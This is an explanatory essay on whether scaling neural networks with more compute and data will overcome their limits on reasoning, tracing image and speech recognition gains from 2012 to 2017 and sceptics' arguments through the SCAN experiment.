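# Will more compute and data overcome the limits of neural networks on reasoning, as they did on perception?

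## What the question asks: network size, compute, data and two kinds of task

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules a programmer wrote. These networks now transcribe speech, label photographs, write software and prove theorems. Between 2012 and 2017, researchers raised their scores to human level on standard tests of image and speech recognition by making them much larger and training them on more data. Many researchers doubted that the same approach would work for reasoning, at least with networks anyone could afford. That doubt is hard to judge without knowing what people mean by "size", "reasoning" and "limit".

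### Parameters, training and loss

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the total. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The network stores these patterns in its weights, which are set by training rather than by a programmer.

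A network's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in it. Nearly all of them are weights, and the number of weights grows quickly because every pair of connected units needs its own. *Estimation*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, works through the 2017 network that introduced the transformer, the design most leading models still use. One block in that network connects 1,024 units to 4,096 and then back to 1,024, which takes 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 8.4 million. The whole network has 213 million parameters.

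Training starts from random parameters, so the first outputs are useless. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes what follows as a loop. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss function measures how wrong it was, and a learning algorithm changes the parameters to reduce the error. The algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, then shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the developers test the network on examples they held back, to check that what it learned applies beyond the training set.

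People had to label each photograph to supply the right answers, but text needs no labels because a network can learn by predicting what comes next. If it is given "the cat jumped on the", the rest of the sentence contains the answer. Developers call this first stage of training pretraining. The network predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The text collection used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens a word.

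Pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions on text the network has not seen. At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Some papers call this loss log-perplexity. A network that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.9, in natural logarithms, means that the network gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 15 percent.

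### Training compute and inference compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers spend on training a network. Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for it that *ScAn-Bench*, a benchmark for methods of studying scale, still used in 2026 (*ScAn-Bench*):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the network makes a prediction using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations. It then learns from the error by working backwards through the layers. Each layer calculates how the loss depends on its own weights and how the loss depends on its inputs. The preceding layer uses the second result in its own calculations. Each of these two calculations takes roughly as much computation as the forward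 pass, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), so together they add 4 operations to the first 2.

Take a network with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European example of a model that used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 370,000 hours of work by H100 chips. At the same efficiency, the 100-billion-parameter network would take about 680,000 chip-hours, or a thousand chips for four weeks. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the safety report described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is more than eighty times what this network would need, so it would be a modest project by recent standards.

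The rule is approximate, but much better than an order-of-magnitude guess. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations layer by layer for six models and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times what the rule gives. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the true factor usually between 5 and 8. Very long inputs raise the factor, because a transformer also compares tokens with one another, and that work grows with the length of the text. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, Epoch AI counts only the parameters used. When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the amount of training data, Epoch AI estimates compute from the number of chips, how long they ran and the share of their peak speed they reached, typically 30 to 50 percent.

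Inference compute is the compute a trained network uses to answer a question. There is no backward pass, so inference takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^11 per token for the 100-billion-parameter network. If the model writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps before its answer, and this makes it process a hundred times as many tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much compute. After 6 trillion tokens, three times the number it trained on, this network would have used as much compute for inference as for training.

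### Practical size

Practical size is the largest network that someone can afford to train and run at a given date. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers usually know their training budget beforehand, because they know how many chips they have and for how long. Within that budget, a larger network must be trained on less data. The same 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would train 50 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The larger network is not always better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model that beat a 280-billion-parameter one on the same compute, by giving it four times the data. The smaller model also cost roughly a quarter as much per token to run, which matters to a company with millions of users.

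All of these constraints change over time. Epoch AI finds that the training compute behind AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. At that pace, a training run a hundred times larger than today's is a little over three years away, if funding keeps up. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. Running costs push in the opposite direction, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. So a claim that no affordable network could do some task needs a date, because it may be correct when made and become false as these constraints change.

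### Perception tasks and cognitive tasks

A perception task requires identifying what is present in an image, a sound or some other sensory input, such as whose face is in a photo or which word a speaker said. A cognitive task requires several steps of inference, planning or abstraction, each of which depends on the ones before, as in a long calculation or a proof. Many tasks are clearly one kind or the other, but many are not.

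Counting overlapping objects requires keeping a running tally as well as recognizing the objects, although it looks like a purely visual task. When three coins lie apart on a table, most people see the number at once. To count thirty in a heap, a person has to judge whether two visible arcs belong to one coin or two, work through the heap in some order and remember which coins are done. Bengio and colleagues listed counting objects in an image among the weak points of leading systems in early 2026. A wrong total alone is not enough to tell whether a system missed a coin or lost count.

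Whether reading an X-ray is a perception task or a reasoning task depends on what the doctor wants to know. Detecting a shadow on the lung is a perception task, and developers can train a network to do it with labelled images, much as they would train one to tell cats from dogs. Deciding whether the shadow is a tumour, an infection or an old scar takes reasoning, because it means weighing the shadow against earlier images, symptoms and how common each disease is. The line between the two also depends on the reader's expertise, since an experienced radiologist may do at a glance some of what a student has to reason out.

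Puzzles presented as pictures have caused the most argument. Each puzzle in the best-known set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many researchers read a low score as a failure of reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the work into four steps: seeing the example grids, inferring the rule, seeing the test grid and applying the rule. They then had vision-language models (language models that also take images) describe each picture in words before attempting the puzzle. The models described each picture separately, so that no description could give away a pattern across pictures.

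On Mini-ARC, a version with smaller grids, this raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 8 to 20 percent. On ACRE, a test in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up, the weak model LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.5 percent when it worked from its own descriptions and 82.5 percent when it worked from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93 percent. Most of the gap between the two models on that test therefore came from differences in perception.

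The wider claim, that about 80 percent of failures were perceptual, deserves more caution. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so when a model misread a grid, they didn't count any reasoning mistake that followed. In their Mini-ARC sample, reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 after the descriptions removed some of the misreadings. Writing a description also gives a model extra inference compute, which may help for reasons unrelated to perception. Both models are also old, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

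*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses cognitive science to reach a similar view of ARC. It places the abstraction in such puzzles between simple visual grouping and high-level thought, but closer to visual grouping. It holds that serious inductive reasoning almost always involves language and explicit hypotheses. That may be too strict as a definition, since a person who finds a hidden rotation rule has surely inferred something. But it explains how a puzzle can be easy for people, whose brains group shapes automatically, and hard for a system that reasons well about text.

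The distinction between perception and reasoning applies better to the steps within a task than to whole tasks. Wang and colleagues used a workable check, which is to give the system an accurate description of the input and see what difficulty remains. If the answer then follows directly, the task was mainly perceptual. This check barely changes a theorem stated in text, so mathematics is a cleaner test of reasoning than any picture puzzle.

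### Four meanings of "limit"

If a network keeps failing on some class of reasoning problems, the failure could have any of four causes, and more compute and data would remove only some of them.

Perhaps the network cannot represent the solution, meaning that no setting of its parameters would give the right answers. Showing this takes a mathematical proof about what a network of a given design and size can compute. Failed training runs can't prove it, however many there are, but it is disproved if even one network of that design and size solves the task, including one whose parameters were written by hand. A proof also holds only under the conditions it assumes. A fixed network does a bounded amount of arithmetic in one pass over its input, but a limit proved for a single pass may not apply to a model that can write down intermediate steps and read them back.

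Training can also fail to find a good setting of the parameters even when one exists. To detect this, researchers hold the network's design and size constant and change how it learns. In distillation, which Bengio and colleagues describe, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the student learns a skill that it never learned from ordinary text, its size was not what held it back. The same would follow if a model learned the skill through reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

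The obstacle may instead be size, if training would find the solution only in a network far larger than is practical at the time. Researchers look for evidence of this by training a series of networks, measuring how the error falls as they grow, and extrapolating the trend. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, so halving the loss would take about 13 doublings, or roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

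Such curves usually describe loss, but the dispute is about ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls with compute along a power law, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities appear as loss falls. They consider the weak version testable, since the curve could flatten. They call the strong version unfalsifiable as it stands, because its defenders do not say which ability will appear and when. A forecaster who names the test, the score and the network size in advance avoids that objection, but still has to defend the assumed link between loss and reasoning.

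The remaining possibility is an error floor, the error that a fitted formula predicts would remain however large the network and its inputs became. Hoffmann and colleagues split pretraining loss into a constant, a term that shrinks with network size and a term that shrinks with training data. For the network of 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, their numbers give a loss of about 1.91, of which 1.69 is the constant, 0.07 comes from limited size and 0.15 from limited training data. They interpret the constant as the entropy of text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. For example, no reader can know which surname a novelist will pick for a new character. Such a floor implies nothing about reasoning, because the answer to a sum can be worked out from the numbers given.

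A floor in reasoning, by contrast, would be a share of problems that models keep getting wrong as size, data and compute all increase, on a test with no mistakes in its answer key. It would be hard to identify on a graph, because over a limited range a curve that is levelling off looks like one that is only slowing down. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a constant term, over six orders of magnitude in network size, and saw no sign of levelling off at the upper end, although they noted that the loss must flatten before reaching zero.

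## 2012 to 2017: larger networks and datasets master image and speech recognition

Around 2012, most computer vision researchers believed they had to design recognition systems by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* recounts that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet, the network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the field's main competition in 2012 by a wide margin. Within three years, similar networks had passed the human score on the competition's test, and by 2017 speech researchers had matched professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone calls.

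### From pixels to a label

AlexNet is a convolutional network, a design that applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. Its input is a photograph cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of 11 × 11 × 3 weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, so the total is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. It then moves the filter along four pixels and repeats the calculation. Covering the whole image produces a map of 55 × 55 totals, which records where the pattern occurs. The network learned these patterns during training, without anyone specifying them. Some filters came to respond to edges and stripes at particular angles, and others to blobs of colour.

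The network next sets every negative total to zero. After some layers it also keeps only the largest number in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so a small shift of the object barely changes what the next layer receives. The second layer's filters run over these maps instead of over pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges. Three more convolutional layers combine these patterns further. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The last produces 1,000 numbers, one for each category in the competition, and a formula turns these into probabilities.

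Because the network applies each filter across the whole image, the 96 filters of its first layer need only about 35,000 weights. If each of that layer's 290,400 outputs had its own weight for each input number, the layer would need about 44 billion. Reusing filters this way assumes that an edge in one corner of a picture is the same kind of thing as an edge in another. Krizhevsky and colleagues called such assumptions strong and mostly correct.

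The design also suits graphics chips. No sum within a layer depends on any other sum in that layer, so a chip can work out thousands of them at once, as one multiplication of large arrays of numbers. According to MacKenzie's *AI's Scale* (2026), neural network specialists realized around 2010 that chips made for video games could do this fast. AlexNet's 60 million parameters were still too many to train on one chip with 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network between two chips, which exchanged results only at certain layers. The chips sat in Krizhevsky's bedroom and took five to six days to go through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times.

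### The ImageNet record

Those photographs came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and her colleagues built by hiring some 49,000 people online to label pictures. From 2010, an annual competition used a part of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. Its main score was top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses. Allowing five guesses is fairer because each photograph has only one official label but may show several objects.

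The slides for *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) chart the winning error rates up to 2015. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) extends the record to 2017, when the organizers retired this part of the competition.

| Year | Winning system | Top-5 error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8 |
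| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3 |
| 2013 | A network of 8 layers | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, 22 layers | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet, 152 layers | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

The runner-up in 2012 used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. AlexNet's 15.3 percent came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent, and five together had 16.4 percent, the figure that some histories give, including the slides. To get from 16.4 to 15.3 percent, Krizhevsky and colleagues added two networks that they had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images. Even the single network beat the runner-up by eight points, so averaging and extra data don't explain the win.

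"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) said its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". This forecast was roughly right about the error rate, but it left out a problem with training deeper networks that took until 2015 to solve.

Adding layers eventually made networks worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained an ordinary network with 18 layers and another with 34. The deeper one had the higher error on new images, 28.5 percent against 27.9 when only the first guess counted. It also had the higher error on its training images, which rules out the usual explanation that a large network memorizes its examples and then fails on new ones. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass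 their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

Kaiming He and colleagues addressed this by adding a shortcut that carries the input of each small group of layers around the group and adds it to the output. If x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute, the group passes on F(x) + x. The layers then only have to learn a change to their input, and if no change would help, training can push their weights towards zero. The shortcuts add no parameters. With them, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0 percent, well below the 27.9 percent of an 18-layer network with the same shortcuts. The team then built a 152-layer network, and averaging the outputs of six such networks of various depths gave the winning 3.57 percent.

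### What the human score measured

The human error rate usually quoted for ImageNet, 5.1 percent, comes from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, built a web page that showed a test photograph next to all 1,000 category names, each with 13 example pictures. The annotator practised on 500 images and then picked five labels for each of 1,500 others, at about one image a minute. GoogLeNet's error rate on those 1,500 images was 6.8 percent. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error rate of 12.0 percent on 258 images, and made nearly half of those mistakes by not noticing that the right category was on the list.

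A person's score depended heavily on how long they had studied the categories. People and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of the first annotator's errors came from confusing similar species or breeds, in a test that includes over 120 kinds of dog. GoogLeNet did much better at telling these apart. About a fifth of its errors were on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and the annotator made no errors of that type. Photo filters caused another 13 percent of GoogLeNet's errors, and it also had trouble with drawings, statues and plush toys.

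*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first error rate below the human figure of 5.1 percent, 4.94 percent, in February 2015, ten months before ResNet, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet. The difference means little, because chance alone can move a score on a sample of 1,500 images by about a point in either direction. ResNet's 3.57 percent beats that annotator more clearly. But when Russakovsky and colleagues counted an image as correct if either of their two annotators had got it right, the human error on the 204 images that both had labelled fell to 2.4 percent. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned against reading its result as a victory over human vision in general, since machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects. Its system made no errors in 113 categories but missed 49 percent of the letter openers and 38 percent of the spotlights.

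### Telephone conversations

A comparable test for speech was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic. The score is the word error rate, the number of words a system inserts, leaves out or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that the rate fell from 43 percent in 1995 to 19.3 percent in 2000, and that IBM's own networks reached 8.0 percent in 2015. Progress had stalled at around 15 percent in the mid-2000s, before neural networks became dominant.

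The speech networks resembled those for images. A recording can be represented as an image, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, and both Microsoft and IBM ran versions of ResNet over it to estimate which speech sound each short slice contained. Other networks, called language models, then scored candidate sentences by how likely their words were to follow one another. In Microsoft's 2017 system, a single sound network with a simple language model got about 8 percent of words wrong. Combining several sound networks lowered the error rate to a little over 7 percent, and neural language models with further combination lowered it to 5.1 percent.

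Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4 percent for transcribing conversational speech. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that number to a "personal communication" and could find no data behind it. To get a better estimate, Microsoft included the test recordings in the weekly batch it sent to a transcription company, without telling the transcribers. One person typed each recording and a second corrected it. They made errors on 5.9 percent of the words, and Microsoft's system made errors on 5.8 percent.

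IBM doubted the reported human error rate and measured it again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three transcribers listened to the recordings three or four times, taking 12 to 14 minutes for each minute of speech, and a fourth checked their work. IBM also used CallHome, a harder set of calls in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

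| | Switchboard (percent) | CallHome (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

By August 2017, the system described in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) had reached an error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. The paper concluded that human performance is a range that depends on effort. The system still trailed the transcriber on CallHome, and effort is a weaker explanation for that gap. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appear in the training recordings, and nearly all the training calls were between strangers. On CallHome, where the speakers and the style of conversation were different, the system's error rate almost doubled,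 while the transcriber's rose by only a third.

Later work found that a machine could transcribe the Switchboard calls more accurately than paid human services. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts. Most of the corrections reversed the effect of a faulty script that had changed every "I'm" to "I am", whatever the speaker had said. With the corrected transcripts and fairer scoring rules, the word error rate of the best research system fell from 4.3 to 2.3 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the best of four human services. However, the research system had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into separate utterances.

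### What more data did

The ImageNet competition was a poor way to study the effect of data, because the training set stayed nearly the same from year to year. AlexNet offers one small clue. Adding a layer and training first on the 15 million images, roughly 12 times as many as in the competition's training set, reduced its test error rate from 18.2 to 16.6 percent.

In 2017 Sun and colleagues at Google tested this on a far larger scale, using hundreds of millions of images that software had labeled, with many errors. They trained networks on larger and larger subsets and measured how well each did on standard vision tasks. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points, and accuracy was still rising when they used the full set. Larger networks also gained more from the extra images than smaller ones did.

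Hestness and colleagues, at Baidu, asked in the same year whether the improvement followed a rule. They trained networks on increasing shares of a dataset, looked for the best network size at each step, and repeated this for images, speech, translation and language modelling. In all four the error followed a power law over a wide range:

error ≈ a × (number of training examples)^(−b)

The exponent b determines how much more data it takes to reduce the error. Halving the error takes about ten times as much data at b = 0.3, and about a thousand times as much at b = 0.1. Hestness and colleagues found much smaller exponents for language than for images and speech, so the same proportional improvement required more data in language. They also found that a better architecture generally lowered the whole curve (a smaller a) without making it steeper. Researchers later fitted similar curves to far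 larger language models, and used others to forecast what further progress would require.

The two studies established that accuracy on perception tasks improved at a fairly predictable rate as developers added data. Neither study shows whether the same is true of reasoning, because Sun and colleagues ran only visual tests and Hestness and colleagues measured only loss for their language models.

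### Photographs of another kind

Speech systems had lost much of their accuracy on the different kind of call in CallHome, and critics raised the same objection about images. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Every network they tried did noticeably worse on the new set. The newest networks did not lose the most, as they should have if developers had simply tuned their networks to the old test over the years, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. So progress on the old test had been real, but "human level" was more fragile than it sounded, because a modest change in how people picked the photographs lowered the scores.

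Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognize objects by shape or texture, using pictures in which the two disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Russakovsky and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2014. Using the best competition entry for each category, they measured accuracy of 90.5 percent on objects without texture, such as punching bags, and 94.6 percent on objects with a little texture.

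Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the preference for texture was not built into the network's design. When they repainted the training images in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer identified the object, the same kind of network learned to rely on shape. This supports the usual reply to both objections, that the networks had learned whatever worked on their training data and would learn more from broader data. Larger networks trained on bigger and more varied collections later narrowed both gaps, though researchers were still testing shape recognition in 2026. The reply is fair, but it implies that the early claims of human-level vision held for only one kind of photograph.

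### How much of the progress was scale?

Hinton said in a 2019 interview, quoted by MacKenzie, that "it was mainly a question of scale". For 2012 that is largely right. Convolutional networks and the method for training them dated from the 1980s, and the 2017 reprint names Li's dataset as the essential missing ingredient. But AlexNet also needed some newer methods to make use of its size. Setting negative totals to zero, instead of using an older, smoother formula, made a small test network learn six times faster. Randomly cropping and mirroring the photographs gave AlexNet more varied examples, without which Krizhevsky and colleagues would have had to use a much smaller network.

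Between 2012 and 2015, the error of a single network fell from 18.2 percent with AlexNet to 4.5 percent with the 152-layer ResNet. More parameters or data can't explain the improvement. The layer sizes that He and colleagues list for ResNet add up to about 60 million parameters, the same as for AlexNet, and both networks learned from the same number of photographs, about 1.2 million. Compute can explain part of the improvement, because ResNet's filters pass over the image in many more layers, so it does about 16 times as much arithmetic on each image.

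Experiments by He and colleagues allow a rough division of the remaining improvement between better design and more computation. In one set of tests, their ordinary 34-layer network had a top-5 error of 10.0 percent. Adding shortcuts cut this to 7.8 percent with no extra arithmetic. Increasing the depth to 152 layers, which took about three times the arithmetic, cut it to 5.7 percent. The two gains look about equal, but without shortcuts the extra layers would probably have increased the error. The 152-layer network also beat VGG, a leading design of 2014, with 25 to 40 percent less arithmetic. Speech recognition followed a similar course. In 2017, Microsoft and IBM both trained acoustic networks of 38 to 67 million parameters on about 2,000 hours of calls, and most of their late gains came from better designs and from combining them.

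A network could also have too many layers for the amount of training data. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer network on a small dataset of 50,000 images. It fitted those images almost perfectly but did worse on new ones than a 110-layer network.

The months before ResNet are instructive for anyone trying to judge a limit from failed attempts. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported that a 30-layer network did clearly worse than a 14-layer one, and suggested that either this was the wrong way to add depth or the task was too simple to need it. Its best system was therefore wider instead of deeper. By December, He and colleagues had shown that the problem was the way depth had been added.

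## 2015 to 2020: the argument that reasoning would not follow

By 2017, networks had learned to recognize objects and words from very large numbers of similar examples. A group of researchers argued that perception can be learned this way but reasoning cannot, because reasoning requires combining familiar parts in new ways. In their view, a network only fills in the gaps between examples it has seen, so it would need examples of nearly every combination, and the data and network size required would grow beyond any practical limit.

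The parts of this argument came from different people, few of whom were hostile to neural networks. François Chollet of Google had written Keras, a popular software library for building them, and Yoshua Bengio had helped found the field.

### Perception as a mapping

In *Deep Learning*, Gary Marcus (2018), a psychologist at New York University, described what a network learns as a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from speech sounds to words or from pixels to labels. He granted that a network with infinite data could in principle represent any finite mapping, and that with unlimited data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. But data are always limited, he argued, so a network must handle cases it has not seen. It does so reliably only when it has many examples and the new cases resemble them, as was true of ImageNet.

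*The limitations of deep learning*, Chollet's 2017 post on the Keras blog, gave a geometric version of the same idea. A photograph is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Each layer of a network stretches or bends this space smoothly, and together the layers gradually separate the categories, like someone uncrumpling a ball of paper. Because the transformation is smooth, nearby points get similar answers. The method therefore works where the training examples cover the space densely.

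Even in perception, dense coverage can require a lot of data. Marcus quoted Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who worried about objects seen from unfamiliar angles. Convolution lets a network recognize a cup anywhere in the picture, but not from every viewpoint. To handle other kinds of variation, developers must add filters or labelled examples, and the number they need grows exponentially.

This part of the argument would have been wrong if the error on some perception task had stopped falling while developers kept adding examples like those in the test. Measurements by Sun and colleagues and by Hestness and colleagues suggested instead that error kept falling. Marcus's list of mistakes, including a 3D-printed turtle that a network took for a rifle, doesn't refute this part of the argument either, because those objects were unlike the training photographs.

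### Combining familiar parts

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people learn quickly because they build new ideas from parts they already have. In one of their examples, someone who has learned to play the Atari game Frostbite can immediately try to lose as fast as possible, or to finish just ahead of a friend. A network that has learned only to maximize its score needs new training for each of these goals.

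This ability is called systematic compositionality, the capacity to understand and produce endless new combinations of known components. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", understands "dax twice" at once. Marcus's example was a "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person can work out from this definition whether they have any schmisters, without having seen a labelled example. Infants may have a simple form of this ability, since Marcus and colleagues found in 1999 that seven-month-olds picked up abstract patterns in made-up speech within two minutes.

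Chollet called the human ability "extreme generalization" and what networks do "local generalization". A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the Moon, while engineers can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the engineers inherit centuries of other people's experiments, but they do learn from more than failed launches.

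Bengio described the difference in terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had popularized. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognizing a face. System 2 is slow, deliberate, step-by-step thinking, such as planning a route through an unfamiliar city. In a lecture in December 2019, Bengio argued that deep learning had mastered System 1 tasks but that larger networks and datasets would not be enough for System 2 tasks. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec had expected the opposite, that reasoning would be easier for machines than perception.

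The sceptics agreed that something was missing from existing neural networks, but disagreed about whether a neural network could supply it. Bengio wanted to keep neural networks and build further assumptions into them. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which he wrote with Anirudh Goyal, proposed assumptions such as that knowledge comes in separate, reusable pieces and that a conscious thought involves only a few of these at a time. Marcus preferred to join networks to symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables.

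The claim that reasoning needs recombination is hard to refute, because any success on a new problem can count as recombination. The best evidence against it would be a system that reliably solved new multi-step problems but failed controlled tests of combining familiar parts. That would mean a system can reason without recombination.

### A network that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus's evidence that networks only fill in gaps came from a small 1997 experiment. He trained a network to copy numbers written in binary, with one input unit for each digit, by switching on the matching output units. He used only even numbers for training. The network then copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, answering 14 when given 15, for example.

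In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110, so the network got only the last digit wrong. The training numbers were all even and so ended in 0, which kept the last input unit off throughout training. A weight changes in proportion to the signal that passes through it, so the weights from that unit never changed. The last output unit learned to stay off whatever the input was.

This mechanism explains why adding units or layers did not help. The network could represent the solution, since the weights could be set by hand so that each input switches on its own output. Training did not find those weights because the examples fitted two rules equally well, "copy the number" and "copy the number but always end in 0". People choose the first because they assume that all the digits work alike. Convolution builds in the same kind of assumption for positions in an image, but Marcus saw no general solution.

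### The SCAN experiment

A much larger test appeared in 2017. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a small artificial language of commands that a network must translate into actions. It has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. For example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" repeats an action three times. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. Each command has exactly one correct translation, so anyone who knows the words and the rules can translate all of them.

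Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, store it as a list of numbers, then produce the actions one by one. They tried 180 variants, with one or two layers of 25 to 400 units, and trained each five times. In each experiment, they kept a different part of the language out of training and tested the networks on new commands. The table gives the scores of the best variant in each experiment and of the variant that did best overall.

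| Commands in the test | Best variant (percent correct) | Best overall variant (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8 | 13.8 |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2 | 0.08 |

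When the test commands were a random sample, the networks did very well with few training examples. After training on 4 percent of the commands, or about 840, the best overall variant got about 93 percent of the new ones right. Lake and Baroni called this an important positive result.

The "jump" test gave a neural network the same problem as "dax". In training, the network saw "run twice", "walk around left" and thousands of similar commands, but it saw "jump" only by itself. When it was then given "jump twice", it almost always failed. It did better when "turn left" was the command shown only by itself, because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen how that action fits into a sequence. The network had not learned that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. Its internal numbers for "run" were close to those for "look" and "walk",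 but its numbers for "jump" were not close to those for any other command.

The network did better when its training included a few commands that combined "jump" with other words. With 8 such commands, it got 38.3 percent of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8 percent, and with 32 it got 88.4 percent. Someone who had understood "twice" as a rule would not need 32 examples. In the "turn left" test, one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left".

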